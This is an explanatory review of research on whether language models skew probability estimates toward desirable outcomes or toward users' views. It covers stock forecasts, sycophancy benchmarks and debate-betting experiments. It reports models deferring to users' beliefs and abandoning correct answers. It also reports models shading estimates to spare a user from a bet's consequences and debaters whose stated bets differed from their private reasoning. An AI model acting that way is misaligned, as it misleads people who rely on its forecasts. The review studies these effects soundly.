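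When the prompt asked for the first number that came to mind, GPT-4's answers averaged 46.7 hours if glubbing was healthy and 36.5 if it was unhealthy. Half of that gap is about 5 hours, or half a standard deviation. The unhealthy version moved the average 8.5 hours from 45, while the healthy version moved it only 1.7. The answers did not shift significantly when the hours had no grades or when the researchers assigned the grades at random.

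GPT-4's estimates of the average stayed close to the true value in all three versions. So making a quantity desirable changed the model's answer when the prompt said there was no correct one, but not when it asked for the average. People behaved similarly in the card experiments, where making a card desirable changed their predictions and hunches much more than their stated probabilities.

A forecast falls somewhere between these two questions, because it has a correct answer but the model has to go beyond the data to give it. Researchers could test forecasts with the same prompt by asking for the chance that a new person glubs for more than 50 hours a week. The bell curve implies about 31%. If the model answered above 31% when glubbing is healthy and below 31% when it is unhealthy, that would be a desirability effect where nobody has a stake.

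### More concepts and models

The published version, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025), reports the same pull in areas such as public health and economic trends. The researchers' online summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), reports that the pull appears across 500 concepts and 15 models, and that it grows with model size and instruction tuning, a form of post-training. Testing more concepts makes the result more general, but it doesn't answer the objection that a model may just favour small numbers. To answer it, the set has to include enough quantities whose ideal is well above the average.

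OptimismBench found the opposite trend with size. At three of the four companies compared, the smaller models had the higher Skew. The results are compatible because Skew measures how opposite answers add up, while the pull measures where a single answer falls.

One of the new tests is closer to practical forecasting. GPT-4 played a doctor and recommended recovery times for patients, and according to the online summary, its answers were shorter than average significantly more often than chance. That could be dangerous if a hospital used the answers to plan discharges. But a doctor recommending a recovery time may reasonably aim for a good one. Researchers could test whether the model's predictions are too optimistic by asking it when each patient will have recovered and comparing its answers with patients' records.

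A model's idea of what is normal could also bias its forecasts towards the ideal. In the 2024 study, Sivaprasad and colleagues had GPT-4 rate short descriptions of teachers, hospitals, vacations and other things by how average, ideal and typical each one was. In 39 of 46 cases, the typicality rating fell on the ideal side of the averageness rating. A forecaster who starts from a "typical" hospital that is better than the average one will expect patients to do too well. However, one of the three typicality questions was whether the description was a "good example", which GPT-4 could have taken as a question about quality.

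### Too many rising shares

Financial forecasts can be checked against what happened. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, built a test in which a model looks up the prices and news available on a given date, then forecasts the return of a large American company's stock over the next 1 to 126 trading days. The forecast dates ran from May 2025 to June 2026, and the researchers ran each model three times on the same 396 tasks:

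| Model | Share of forecasts that predicted a gain | Share with the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 69% | 78.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.2% | 79.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 70% | 81.6% |

The stocks rose in 51% of the tasks. For GPT-5.6, these figures imply that about 20% of its forecasts predicted a gain for a stock that then fell, while about 2% predicted a fall for a stock that then rose. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks where the evidence available at the time supported the move that followed. This makes the wrong predictions of gains more striking, because there should have been signs that those stocks would fall.

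Still, an unbiased forecaster can predict more gains than occur. Suppose returns average +1% with a standard deviation of 10%, so about 54% of them are positive. A forecaster with weak evidence keeps her forecasts close to the average, with a standard deviation of only 4% around the same +1%. She predicts a gain about 60% of the time, although her forecasts are right on average. To predict gains 70% of the time, she would have to expect an average return of about 2%, twice the true average. This caution can therefore explain part of the models' lean, but probably not all of it.

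The three models' forecasts were cautious, with the typical predicted move about 40% of the size of the actual one. The share of predicted gains also can't show whether the models overestimated returns on average. If a model predicts +1% for two stocks, and one gains 5% while the other loses 3%, it has predicted one gain too many, but its average forecast is right.

*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024) does compare the size of the forecasts with the outcomes, though for older models. ChatGPT's expected returns were significantly higher than both the stocks' past averages and the returns that followed. The paper suggests that the model may have picked up over-optimism from its training data. If so, the model would be repeating other people's optimism about share prices, and might not favour good outcomes in general.

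Another possible cause is that models expect recent trends to continue. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) gave a model only monthly returns, without company names or dates. With earlier months held fixed, the model's forecast for the next month was about 0.4 percentage points higher for each extra point of return in the latest month. A model that extrapolates this way will predict too many gains after the market rises and too many losses after it falls.

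The tone of the news could matter too. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) had a model predict from short news alerts whether companies' returns would be positive or negative. To reduce what it calls the model's optimism bias, it adjusted an internal feature that corresponds to positive sentiment. Cheerful language may make a model's predictions too favourable even when a higher share price wouldn't be good for anyone.

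None of these studies varied whether a rise was good. A rising price is good for shareholders but bad for traders who have bet on a fall, and a forecast that is too high could reflect a bias towards good outcomes or just towards higher numbers. Forecasts of unemployment, hospital waiting times or the length of building projects would help to separate these explanations, because lower numbers are better there. OptimismBench includes ten scenarios about work projects, but the projects never took place, so nobody can say whether the models were too optimistic about them. A model biased towards good outcomes should underestimate how long real projects take, whereas one biased towards higher numbers should overestimate it.

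## Do forecasts rise when the user hopes for an outcome?

Nobody has clearly shown that forecasts rise when the user hopes for an outcome. Several experiments have found that models' answers move towards what a user *believes*, but very few have varied what the user wants. In the closest test, users mentioned a planned investment, and the models' forecasts didn't consistently move in the direction the user would have liked.

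### Belief, hope and stake

Suppose the founder's product needs approval from a regulator she can't influence, and she asks a model how likely approval is. She might reveal a belief ("I think they'll approve it"), a hope ("I really want them to approve it") or a stake ("I've put my savings into this"). Only the hope and the stake show that she wants approval.

The founder's belief and her hope may both be evidence that the regulator will approve her product, but her hope is usually weaker evidence because almost every founder wants approval, whether or not the product is good. Her stake can also be informative if she chose it, because people tend to invest in what they expect to succeed, but inherited shares are not evidence of what the regulator will decide.

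A stake can also change what the model should advise without changing the probability. If approval has a 60% chance and would double her money, investing £1,000 of spare cash may be sensible, but investing next year's mortgage payments probably isn't. The model should say 60% in both cases. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) similarly studies advice separately from probability. It keeps the scenario and probability fixed, describes the probability as a chance of gain or of loss, and checks whether the model's advice changes more than it does when the same prompt is repeated.

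A model that mixes advice into its probability estimates could hide a desirability effect. To urge caution, it might tell someone risking her savings that the chance of success is 50% instead of 60%. If it also tends to raise its forecasts to please people, the two effects could cancel out.

### How BASIL measures the effect of a user's belief

Atwell and colleagues studied beliefs. In one of their tasks, a model reads part of a conversation, such as a negotiation between neighbours at a campsite over food, water and firewood, and estimates the chance of a particular ending. Each question includes a piece of evidence that should make that ending more likely, for example that both people are willing to compromise. The model answers three versions:

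1. With no opinion, the prompt says to suppose that the evidence is true and asks for the probability.
2. With a third party's opinion, someone with a common first name believes the conversation will end this way because of the evidence.
3. With the user's opinion, the same sentence begins "I believe".

The researchers measure the shifts between versions in log-odds. Suppose the model answers 40% when the prompt gives no opinion, 48% when it gives the third party's and 55% when it gives the user's. The log-odds of these answers are ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.41, ln(0.48/0.52) = −0.08 and ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. The total shift is therefore 0.61, of which 0.33 comes from the third party's opinion and the other 0.28 from having the user hold that opinion.

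Atwell and colleagues used 500 conversation excerpts, along with 500 scenarios for two other tasks, judging whether an action is moral and whether it is socially acceptable. They tested mostly small models released between 2023 and 2025:

| Model | Total shift | Shift with third party's opinion | Further shift with user's opinion | Further shift, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.16 | −0.04 | 1.16 | 26 points |
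| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.55 | −0.08 | 0.62 | 15 points |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 9 points |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 5 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 2 points |

The further shift is statistically significant for every model. The two parts don't always add up to the total, possibly because answers of 0% and 100% have no finite log-odds and drop out of some comparisons.

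GPT-4o mini moves a 50% forecast by about 8 points to agree with a third party and only about 2 more to agree with the user. Without the third-party version, a researcher would attribute the whole 10-point shift to agreement with the user. The third-party version also corrects for a difference in wording. The no-opinion prompt tells the model to suppose that the evidence is true, while the other two prompts only report that somebody cites it and differ from each other in little except who is speaking.

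The size of the effect depends on how the prompt is worded and how the model's answer is obtained. Averaging five sampled answers instead of taking the single most likely one reduced the further shift for Llama 3.2 1B from 1.16 to 0.35. In a small check on Llama 3.2 3B, changing "believe" to "pretty sure" raised the shift from 0.62 to 0.86.

Atwell and colleagues also tested whether the user's opinion makes a model's judgments less coherent. They asked each model for the probability of the outcome before it saw the evidence, and for how likely the evidence would be if the outcome did or didn't happen. If a model answers 40%, 60% and 30%, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 57% after the evidence. If the model instead says 50% without the user's opinion and 55% with it, the opinion has moved the model closer to the 57% implied by its other answers.

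Opinions generally increased this error when the model's answer was already too high and reduced it when the answer was too low. This is almost an arithmetic certainty, because the comparison included only cases where the opinion had raised the answer. Still, a smaller error doesn't prove that the user's opinion had no effect on the model.

### Why a belief is a poor substitute for a hope

In some of the conversations, the user predicts a charitable donation or a deal. In others, the user predicts a personal attack, which they presumably don't want. A model that agrees with both predictions is deferring to the user's belief. If hope has an additional effect, "I believe both speakers will be happy" should shift the model's forecast more than "I believe this will end in a personal attack". The existing data could be used to check this, but the conversations differ in other ways too, so the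 result would only be suggestive.

Other research on sycophancy has the same limitation, because the user thinks an answer is right but has no evident reason to want it to be. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models probability problems along with a wrong answer that people typically reach, sometimes with a plausible justification. Every model configuration became less accurate. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study of medical and mathematical questions in which models abandoned a correct answer in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed.

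### A user with money at stake

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) came closer to testing desirability. It asked models for the probability that the "AI bubble" bursts within five years. In another version of the prompt, the user first says they are thinking of investing in a named AI company and that the investment works out only if the bubble doesn't burst soon. The study used six companies and collected 100 replies to each prompt.

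Each shift is measured as a fraction of how far the forecast could have moved in that direction. If a model says 40% without the investment and 36% with it, the shift is (40 − 36) / 40 = 0.10. A model's score is the mean of two averages, one for the investment shifts and one for the shifts on a set of questions about users' beliefs. On a scale up to 100, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 9, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 10, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored highest, at 35. The other five models scored between 11 and 20.

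These scores don't measure the effect of the stake alone. A model that scores 10 might have shifted by 0.20 for beliefs and not at all for investments.

A more serious problem appeared when an earlier round of testing reversed the stake. A short-seller profits when prices fall and so would want the bubble to burst, but mentioning a plan to short-sell also *lowered* every model's estimate of the chance that it would. Suppose a model's estimate is 40% with no stake mentioned, 34% when given to the investor and 36% when given to the short-seller. Comparing the investor's forecast with the neutral one suggests a bias of 6 points, but *v*, which is half the gap between the investor's and short-seller's forecasts, is only 1 point.

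Phan and colleagues give the direction of the short-seller's shift but not its size, so *v* can't be calculated. They suggest that the investment score may partly reflect models discouraging the user's plan. That could explain why the models gave the short-seller a lower probability of a crash, but not why they also gave the investor a lower one, which is encouraging. Perhaps any mention of a financial plan makes these models treat a crash as less likely.

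Missing answers add to the uncertainty. Fable, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 gave a usable number in only 14% to 43% of replies to the neutral question. For example, if a model is more likely to give a number when its estimate is high, the neutral average will be too high and the investor's forecast will look more biased than it is.

Several of the questions about beliefs concern good news, such as a treatment that halts Alzheimer's disease by 2040. The user claims to work in the field and says either that the breakthrough is coming sooner than people realise or that they doubt it. Fable, Opus 5 and Gemini moved their estimates 1–7% of the way to 100% for the believer and 22–34% of the way to 0% for the sceptic. An estimate that started at 60% would therefore rise by at most 3 points or fall by 13 to 20. DeepSeek moved about half of the way in either direction.

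If these models had mainly shifted their forecasts toward good news, the believer should have had more influence. But users with inside knowledge offer evidence as well as an opinion, and the study had no third-party version to measure the value of that evidence. The researchers also chose these questions because earlier tests had shown movement in both directions, so the results can't show how common such shifts are.

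### When the estimate itself decides what happens

The investment question comes from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), where the user always mentions an investment and only the company varies. In another experiment from the paper, the user asks the model to estimate a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions a bet with a friend that depends on whether the model's estimate is above a threshold. The threshold is the model's median estimate when no bet is mentioned, so an unbiased model's estimates should fall on each side about half the time.

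In one variation, the user and the friend have to run 200 metres naked if the estimate falls on the wrong side. The bias there was at or near the largest of any variation. In another variation, the estimate decides whether the user or the friend picks a charity. Claude models favoured the user, though less strongly than they favoured a good cause over a bad one in the original version.

So what happens to the user can change a model's estimate. But in this bet, the consequences depend on the estimate rather than the true number of spots, so a model can save the user from the run by choosing a lower number. Raising the forecast of a regulator's approval does nothing to make approval happen. The giraffe experiment shows that models will shade an estimate to bring about a result, which is different from expecting an event because the user wants it.

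### Patients, friends and other hopeful users

Medical prognosis is an obvious place to look for this effect, but existing tests vary other things. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) includes a patient with advanced pancreatic cancer and a median life expectancy of four to five months, who feels positive about "beating this by Christmas". The model chooses between withholding some details to maintain hope and disclosing everything immediately. If the patient's optimism changed that choice, that would not show that it had also raised the model's estimate of the chance of survival.

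*Affective-ROPTester* (2025) asks for a medical prediction about an eye disease in premature babies. Its optimistic prompt tells the model that it is an ophthalmologist who believes most patients can avoid the disease, so a lower estimate could mean that the model is following its instructions. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) compares positively and negatively worded questions about the same treatment, but a user can word a question positively without hoping for a cure.

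Research on personal advice comes closest to questions about relationships, but it mostly measures approval. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) describes studies that compare how often models and people endorse dubious behaviour, offer emotional validation or use indirect language. It objects that models may differ from people for reasons other than sycophancy, such as different moral judgments. Endorsing someone's decision to text an ex is also different from predicting that the ex will reply. Cho and Koshiyama did ask for probabilities on behalf of a friend, but their score can't detect a shift towards what the friend wants.

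There seems to be no published experiment that gives a model the same evidence about an election, a sports match or a business plan and varies only which result the user hopes for.

In an informal experiment, GPT-4o estimated the chance that researchers would solve AI alignment before 2040, with a prompt that described the audience as either a researcher or a policymaker. Adding that the model was trying to reassure this person raised the estimate by nearly 30% for both audiences. But the experiment covered only one question, with eight conversations per version of the prompt. The result also may not apply to users who only say they are hopeful, because they haven't asked for reassurance.

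### Why a hope might change the answer

One possible cause is post-training, which may reward good news, but the evidence so far is about agreement with users' beliefs. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared models before and after training them to sound warmer. The warm models made 12.1 percentage points more errors than the originals when users stated false beliefs and expressed emotions. They also made 6.8 points more errors on ordinary questions, so about half of the 12.1-point difference reflects a general loss of reliability.

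A direct test of whether training encourages the bias would be to run a developer's reward model on two replies that are identical except that one forecasts 40% and the other 55%. Training encourages the bias if the reward model scores the 55% reply higher when the user hopes for the event and the 40% reply higher when she dreads it. The desirability effect should then also be larger after preference training than before it.

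Alternatively, a model may treat the user's hope as evidence about the case. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) offers some support for this. When a seemingly reliable source contradicted the user's stated belief, models sided with the source more often than with the user, which a simple tendency to please the user wouldn't explain. But Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, found that a bare complaint lowered Gemini agents' confidence by the same amount whether their work was right or wrong, so if the agents were weighing evidence, they did so crudely.

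If a model treats hope as evidence about the outcome, a stranger's hope should raise the forecast about as much as the user's, and a founder's hope should raise it more than the hope of someone who knows nothing about the product. The effect should disappear if the prompt makes clear that the hope carries no information. If the forecast still shifts, that would favour the explanation that the model adjusts its forecast to please the user.

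A model might also keep its estimate the same but describe it more favorably to a user who hopes for the outcome. It could tell both the founder and her rival that approval has a 40% chance, but call this "a real chance" when answering the founder and "unlikely" when answering the rival. To detect this, researchers could remove the number from each reply and ask readers to guess it. If the stated numbers match but readers guess higher for the founder's reply, only the wording has changed.

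BASIL and CheatBench collect only a single number, so they can't detect softened wording. They might also exaggerate the effect on the number, because a model that can't soften its wording can accommodate the user's hopes only by changing the number. Collecting full replies as well would show whether the number moves less when the model can also soften its wording.

### An office sweepstake

In an office sweepstake, people draw teams from a hat and win money if their team wins. A user who says "I drew Norway" has a clear reason to want Norway to win, but the draw is not evidence of how good Norway is. A sweepstake would therefore be a better test than an investment the user chose.

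Researchers could give a model the same match preview each time and vary only a sentence about whether the user has drawn one team in a sweepstake, drawn the other, or not entered. Other versions could say that a stranger has drawn the team, that the user merely hopes it wins, or that the user predicts it will. Comparing the forecasts for the two draws gives *v* for a stake, and asking about both winning and not winning removes the effect of acquiescence. Varying the prize from £5 to £5,000 would show whether a larger stake shifts the forecast more. Asking separately how much more to bet would show whether the model gives its caution as advice or builds it into the probability.

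The experiment could be small. If a model's answers typically vary by about 10 points, 200 matches with one answer per version should be enough to detect a shift of 2 points, which is about the size of the effect that a user's belief had on GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The same method would work for business forecasts, with a user who has inherited shares in one of two competing companies.

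## Does being assigned a side make a model surer that its side will win?

Models that argue for a side in a debate rate its chances too highly, and most become surer as the debate goes on. The main evidence for this comes from Prasad and Nguyen's *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, which used models available by early 2025. Nobody has clearly shown that wanting to win is the cause, because no published experiment seems to have shown the same finished debate to a model with a side and to one without.

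### Sixty debates with bets

Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. One model argued for the motion (the proposition) and another argued against it (the opposition). Each debate had three rounds, and after every speech the debater stated its confidence that it would win as a bet from 0 to 100. The opponent could not see the bets. A jury of models later read the speeches without seeing the bets and chose a winner.

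In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their own chance of winning at 75% or more.

A debater might have a good reason to expect to beat a different model, so Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate identical copies of themselves. They repeated this with a prompt that gave the odds as exactly 50%, and with bets that the opponent could see. Besides trying prompts that asked for self-criticism, they tested a variant that called the opponent highly skilled. The last column doubles the average closing bet to give the average total for the two sides:

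| Condition | After opening | After closing | Both sides' closing bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, private bets | 72.9 | 83.3 | 167 |
| Identical models, private bets | 64.1 | 75.2 | 150 |
| Identical models, told the odds are 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 114 |
| Identical models, public bets | 63.5 | 74.2 | 148 |
| Opponent called highly skilled | 63.9 | 70.6 | 141 |

Models' opening bets were about 9 points lower when they faced a copy of themselves, so some of their confidence in the main condition may have come from believing they were the better debater. Their bets still rose to about 71 when they were told the opponent was highly skilled, although that description should have pushed the bets towards 50 or below.

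The result for public bets is hard to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about whether the prompt stated the 50% odds. The main text treats them as implied, but an appendix quotes a sentence that states them. If the prompt included that sentence, making the bets public raised them by 14 to 17 points, which looks like bluffing. If it didn't, the right comparison is with the private bets between identical models, and making the bets public made almost no difference.

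Arguing for a side doesn't always make a model more confident. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an exception to the average, did not become surer as its debates went on. However, with sixty debates among ten models, each model took part in only about twelve, which is too few to rank the models very precisely.

### Why the two bets should sum to 100

The opposition won about 70% of the debates, so debaters had good reason to be confident when arguing against a motion and to expect defeat when arguing for one. If both sides had known these odds, they would have bet about 70 and 30. The two bets should add up to 100 however lopsided the motion is, but they added up to about 167.

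In a single debate, two honest debaters' bets can add up to more or less than 100 if each knows something the other doesn't. Over many debates, though, a calibrated debater's average bet equals the share of debates it wins. Every debate has one winner, so calibrated debaters' bets must average 50 across both sides, whatever each has read. The closing bets were therefore about 33 points too high on average.

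This excess can't be attributed to desirability alone, because every debater was betting on its own victory. In the additive model, where *a* is the effect of acquiescence and *v* is the effect of desirability, the proposition side, with a true chance *P* of winning, answers *P* + *a* + *v*, and the opposition answers 100 − *P* + *a* + *v*. The answers sum to 100 + 2(*a* + *v*), so the 33 points combine both effects with anything else that makes a debater favour its own case. If a single adviser answered a complementary pair of questions, *v* would cancel out of the sum.

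Asking debaters for the chance that they will *lose* would separate the two. Suppose a debater gives itself an 83% chance of winning and, in a separate copy of the conversation, a 37% chance of losing. The answers sum to 120%, so *a* is half the excess over 100%, or 10 points. If the true chance of winning is 50%, the remaining 23 points come from having a side. Those points might still have little to do with wanting to win, because a debater also differs from a neutral party in its role and in what it has written.

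### Other reasons for a high bet

Models are often overconfident about their own work even when they haven't been assigned a side. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) gave five models 10,000 reasoning problems and found that their confidence was mostly above 90%, though their accuracy varied considerably. A model that usually rates its own work highly would also bet high on winning a debate. This could explain why the opening bets are high, but not why they then rise.

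Another possibility is that a debater counts its own latest speech but overlooks the reply it hasn't read. Suppose each speech multiplies the odds of its side by 2.7. A debater that has read only its own opening speech would put its chances at 2.7 to 1, or 73%, which matches the average opening bet. By the end, it has read three of its own speeches and two of its opponent's. If it weighs them equally, two on each side cancel out and it should bet 73% again. To reach 83%, it would have to give its opponent's speeches only about 70% as much weight as its own. The missing reply therefore can't explain the rise unless debaters also undervalue the opposing speeches they have read.

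They may undervalue them because models trust text more when it appears to be their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested this on six open models by presenting each possible answer to multiple-choice questions, right or wrong, as something either the model or the user had said. When asked for a percentage, the models were on average 18 points more confident in an answer that appeared to be their own. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for the larger Qwen3 model.

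Those models had not chosen the answers that the researchers attributed to them, just as a debater doesn't choose its side. The effect is large enough to explain much of the excess confidence in the debates, and it could grow as a debater's own speeches accumulate. It is probably the best-supported explanation other than a wish to win, although nobody has measured it on debate speeches.

The word "bet" might mislead a debater too. If a bettor wins or loses exactly what she stakes, she maximizes her expected gain by staking everything whenever her chance of winning is above 50%. With a 55% chance, a bet of 100 gains 10 points on average, while a bet of 55 gains 5.5. A model that reasons this way would bet far more than its confidence. A model could also bet high to show commitment to its case. Prasad and Nguyen found that models' private reasoning sometimes differed from the confidence they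 gave publicly, which suggests that at least some bets were strategic.

Finally, a debater might be playing the role of a confident advocate. But when debaters were told that the odds were even, their opening bets averaged exactly 50. This counts against role-play as a full explanation, since a debater playing a confident advocate would still have bet high.

The same result also seems to count against a desirability effect. Telling a debater the odds doesn't make it want to win any less, so a wish that shifts every estimate should have raised those opening bets too. But a model can simply repeat a probability given in the prompt, as in Yongsatianchot and Marsella's experiments. The later rise to 57.1 is more informative. It happened despite the stated odds and between identical models, so something about the debate itself raised the bets. A wish to win could still have contributed by making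 a debater read the exchange more favourably, but a simpler explanation is that the debater found its own arguments convincing.

### The same debate with and without a side

A good control would be to show fresh copies of the model the finished transcript of a debate and ask each copy how likely one side is to win. Some copies would have no side. Others would learn that they represent the proposition or the opposition, some before reading and some only after. Still others would see one side's speeches as their own earlier messages. The question would name the proposition for some copies and the opposition for others, so that acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests, cancels out.

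Suppose the results, averaged over both sides, looked like this:

| Who gives the odds | Average chance for own side |
|---|---|
| A reader with no side | 50% |
| A reader who learns its side after reading | 53% |
| A reader who learns its side before reading | 57% |
| A reader who sees one side's speeches as its own | 72% |
| The original debater | 83% |

In this invented example, having a side adds 3 points after the evidence has been presented, and reading the debate with a side in mind adds 4 more. Apparent authorship adds another 15. The remaining 11 points must come from something else about being the debater, such as being told to argue or being asked to bet.

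Even the first 3 points could come from the model playing its assigned role. To isolate the effect of a wish, researchers could tell half of the readers that they represent the proposition but will benefit if the opposition wins. A desirability effect should make these readers surer that the opposition will win, whereas an effect of the role should make them surer that the proposition will.

The jury in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment is the closest thing to a neutral reader, but it chose the winners. Its decisions determine whether a bet was right, so they can't also serve as an independent estimate of the odds.

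Other researchers have run parts of this control. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), researchers induced either a correct or a mistaken belief in model judges, which then followed the same debate. Accuracy rose from 83.7% to 98.8% among judges given the correct belief and from 22.1% to 32.6% among those given the mistaken one, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

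The researchers then placed one judge of each kind in a room with a human judge. The two models agreed in 36.0% of rooms before the debate and in 33.7% after the debate and discussion. People who started with the mistaken belief ended up right 41.7% of the time, compared with 24.4% for the models.

A model's starting position can therefore determine how it judges a debate, even when it wrote none of the arguments. But these judges had a belief about which side was right, not a wish for that side to win. Their confidence also stayed at about the same high level, whereas Prasad and Nguyen's debaters grew more confident. This difference weakly suggests that writing for a side raises confidence more than reading does, but the tasks were very different.

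Another partial control suggests the opposite. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people invite challenges to an opinion and say when a reply has changed their mind. The researchers matched 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, judged each reply both as the poster, deciding whether their own view had changed, and as an outside observer, predicting whether the poster's view would change.

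All eight models were easier to persuade when playing the poster than when observing. If holding a position made models defend it, the reverse should have happened. Models playing the poster also varied widely. The error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 about 33%, whereas half of the replies had changed the real poster's mind.

The forum may explain the direction of this result, because people who post there ask for counterarguments, and a model playing one of them may be acting open-minded. The model also has no contest to win. Still, Chen and colleagues show that giving a model a position doesn't always make it resist counterarguments. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that persuasion often shifted GPT-5's stated beliefs, with the rate reaching 72.7% when the persuasion relied on relevant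 facts. So the debaters' rising bets don't reflect a general inability to respond to opposing arguments.

Prasad and Nguyen's debates don't seem to have been repeated with models released in 2026. Newer models may be more coherent within one conversation, as Potash found for evidence in a prompt, but that wouldn't make two debaters' bets sum to 100, because each debater could be consistent and still expect to win.

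### College debaters

People overrate their chances in debates too. Prasad and Nguyen compare their models with college debaters from an earlier study, who put their chance of winning at 65% on average. If that sample included as many winners as losers, the students were about 15 points too confident, compared with 23 points for the models after their opening speeches.

The students' answers varied far more than the models'. Some of that variation may be sensible, since a student can know that she drew a weak opponent or prepared badly, while a model starting a conversation has little information about either. People who can tell good prospects from bad ones but are somewhat too hopeful about both can produce a mean of 65% with a wide spread. The models' narrower range suggests that their answers differed less between the debates they would win and those they would lose.

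The comparison doesn't show the cause in either group. A student who has prepared one side of a motion for days knows its best arguments, and a model has its own speeches in front of it. In the lawsuit experiments, the gap between plaintiffs and defendants was much smaller when participants learned their side only after reading the file. A similar test, with sides assigned after the arguments have been read, would be equally useful for human and model debaters.

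### Arguing against one's own view

A model may already favor one side of a motion before it is assigned a side to argue. If it is assigned the other side, it should perhaps expect to lose, so a high bet on that side would be more surprising than a high bet on the side it favors. To separate these cases, researchers have to ask for the model's view before assigning it a side.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, did this for moral dilemmas and other contested questions, although they studied how well models argue, not the models' estimates of their chances of winning. They tested four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, by asking each question five times and again in different words. They discarded every question that any model answered inconsistently, which left 145 of 300. The models debated one another on both sides of the remaining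 questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

The models won more often when they argued for their stated views. But when GPT-5 compared arguments by the same model on the same question, it rated those against the model's stated view as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. A model predicting whether it will win therefore has conflicting evidence, because arguing against its stated view may come with a better-looking argument but a lower chance of winning.

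Before some debates, Carro and colleagues also described a judge whose personality clashed with the model's own view, then let the model choose a side. The models tended to choose the side that would suit the judge. The researchers regard this as sycophantic, but a debater trying to win would also do this if it could estimate which side had the better odds. A model with that ability might make more realistic bets if it had to assess the judge before writing anything.

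The second speaker had a significant advantage when the debaters took turns. Anyone repeating the betting experiment in that format should balance the speaking order. Otherwise, a model that correctly expects to benefit from speaking last will look overconfident in half of the debates.

When a question has a known correct answer, a model's knowledge sometimes overrides the side it was assigned. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that debaters often conceded when assigned an incorrect answer. The researchers called this a self-defeating bias and reduced it by choosing wrong answers that were easier to defend. Policy motions rarely have a known correct answer, so a debater has less reason to concede or to doubt its own case.

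### Lawyers and other partisans

Law is the most realistic setting for an assigned side, because a client may settle or go to trial depending on the odds her lawyer gives. The experiments so far test what a model selects from the evidence, before it estimates the odds.

In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. In criminal cases, the model wrote as a judge, prosecutor or defence attorney, or with no role. Other models then listed the facts and legal reasoning in each decision, labelled each item as good or bad for the defence, and checked which ones appeared in the summary.

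Models writing as defence attorneys included fewer of the facts, even though o1's summaries in that role were about twice as long as those with no role (670 words against 337). To measure favouritism, Cho and colleagues subtracted the share of unfavourable items that a summary included from the share of favourable ones. The two numbers in each cell come from different evaluator models, GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1, and positive numbers favour the defence:

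| Role | Facts (points) | Legal reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Defence attorney | +1.2, +4.1 | −2.5, −3.6 |
| No role | +4.7, +4.8 | −4.4, −6.1 |
| Prosecutor | +0.1, +1.9 | −9.3, −10.5 |

The researchers conclude that models given an adversarial role favour facts that help their side, but the evidence is thin. Summaries written with no role favoured the defence slightly more than summaries written for the defence, and the gap between defence and prosecution was only 1 to 2 points. In legal reasoning, the summaries followed the expected order, with those written with no role falling between defence and prosecution, which were about 7 points apart. But scores typically varied by about 5 points between the combinations of models tested, so the 7-point gap is only suggestive.

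Lawyers who read a small sample of the summaries saw a much clearer difference. They judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, but fewer than 20% of its prosecution summaries favourable to that side. The sample included only five criminal cases, but the lawyers may also have noticed emphasis and phrasing that a count of facts would miss.

The prompts limit what can be inferred about motivation from this result. They instructed the defence attorney to present supporting arguments and rebut the other side, but instructed the prosecutor to consider evidence in both directions, as Swiss law requires. A one-sided defence summary could therefore simply reflect the instructions. It would still mislead anyone who used it to estimate a client's chances. To find out whether the role also changes the model's own estimate, researchers could give it the file of an undecided case,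 assign it a client, and ask how the court will rule.

The design of *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) could easily include that question. Four advocate models write the most convincing arguments they can for each party in 15 legal disputes, and another model acts as the judge. Asking the advocates to predict the ruling before and after they write would show how much of any bias comes from being assigned a client and how much from arguing the case.

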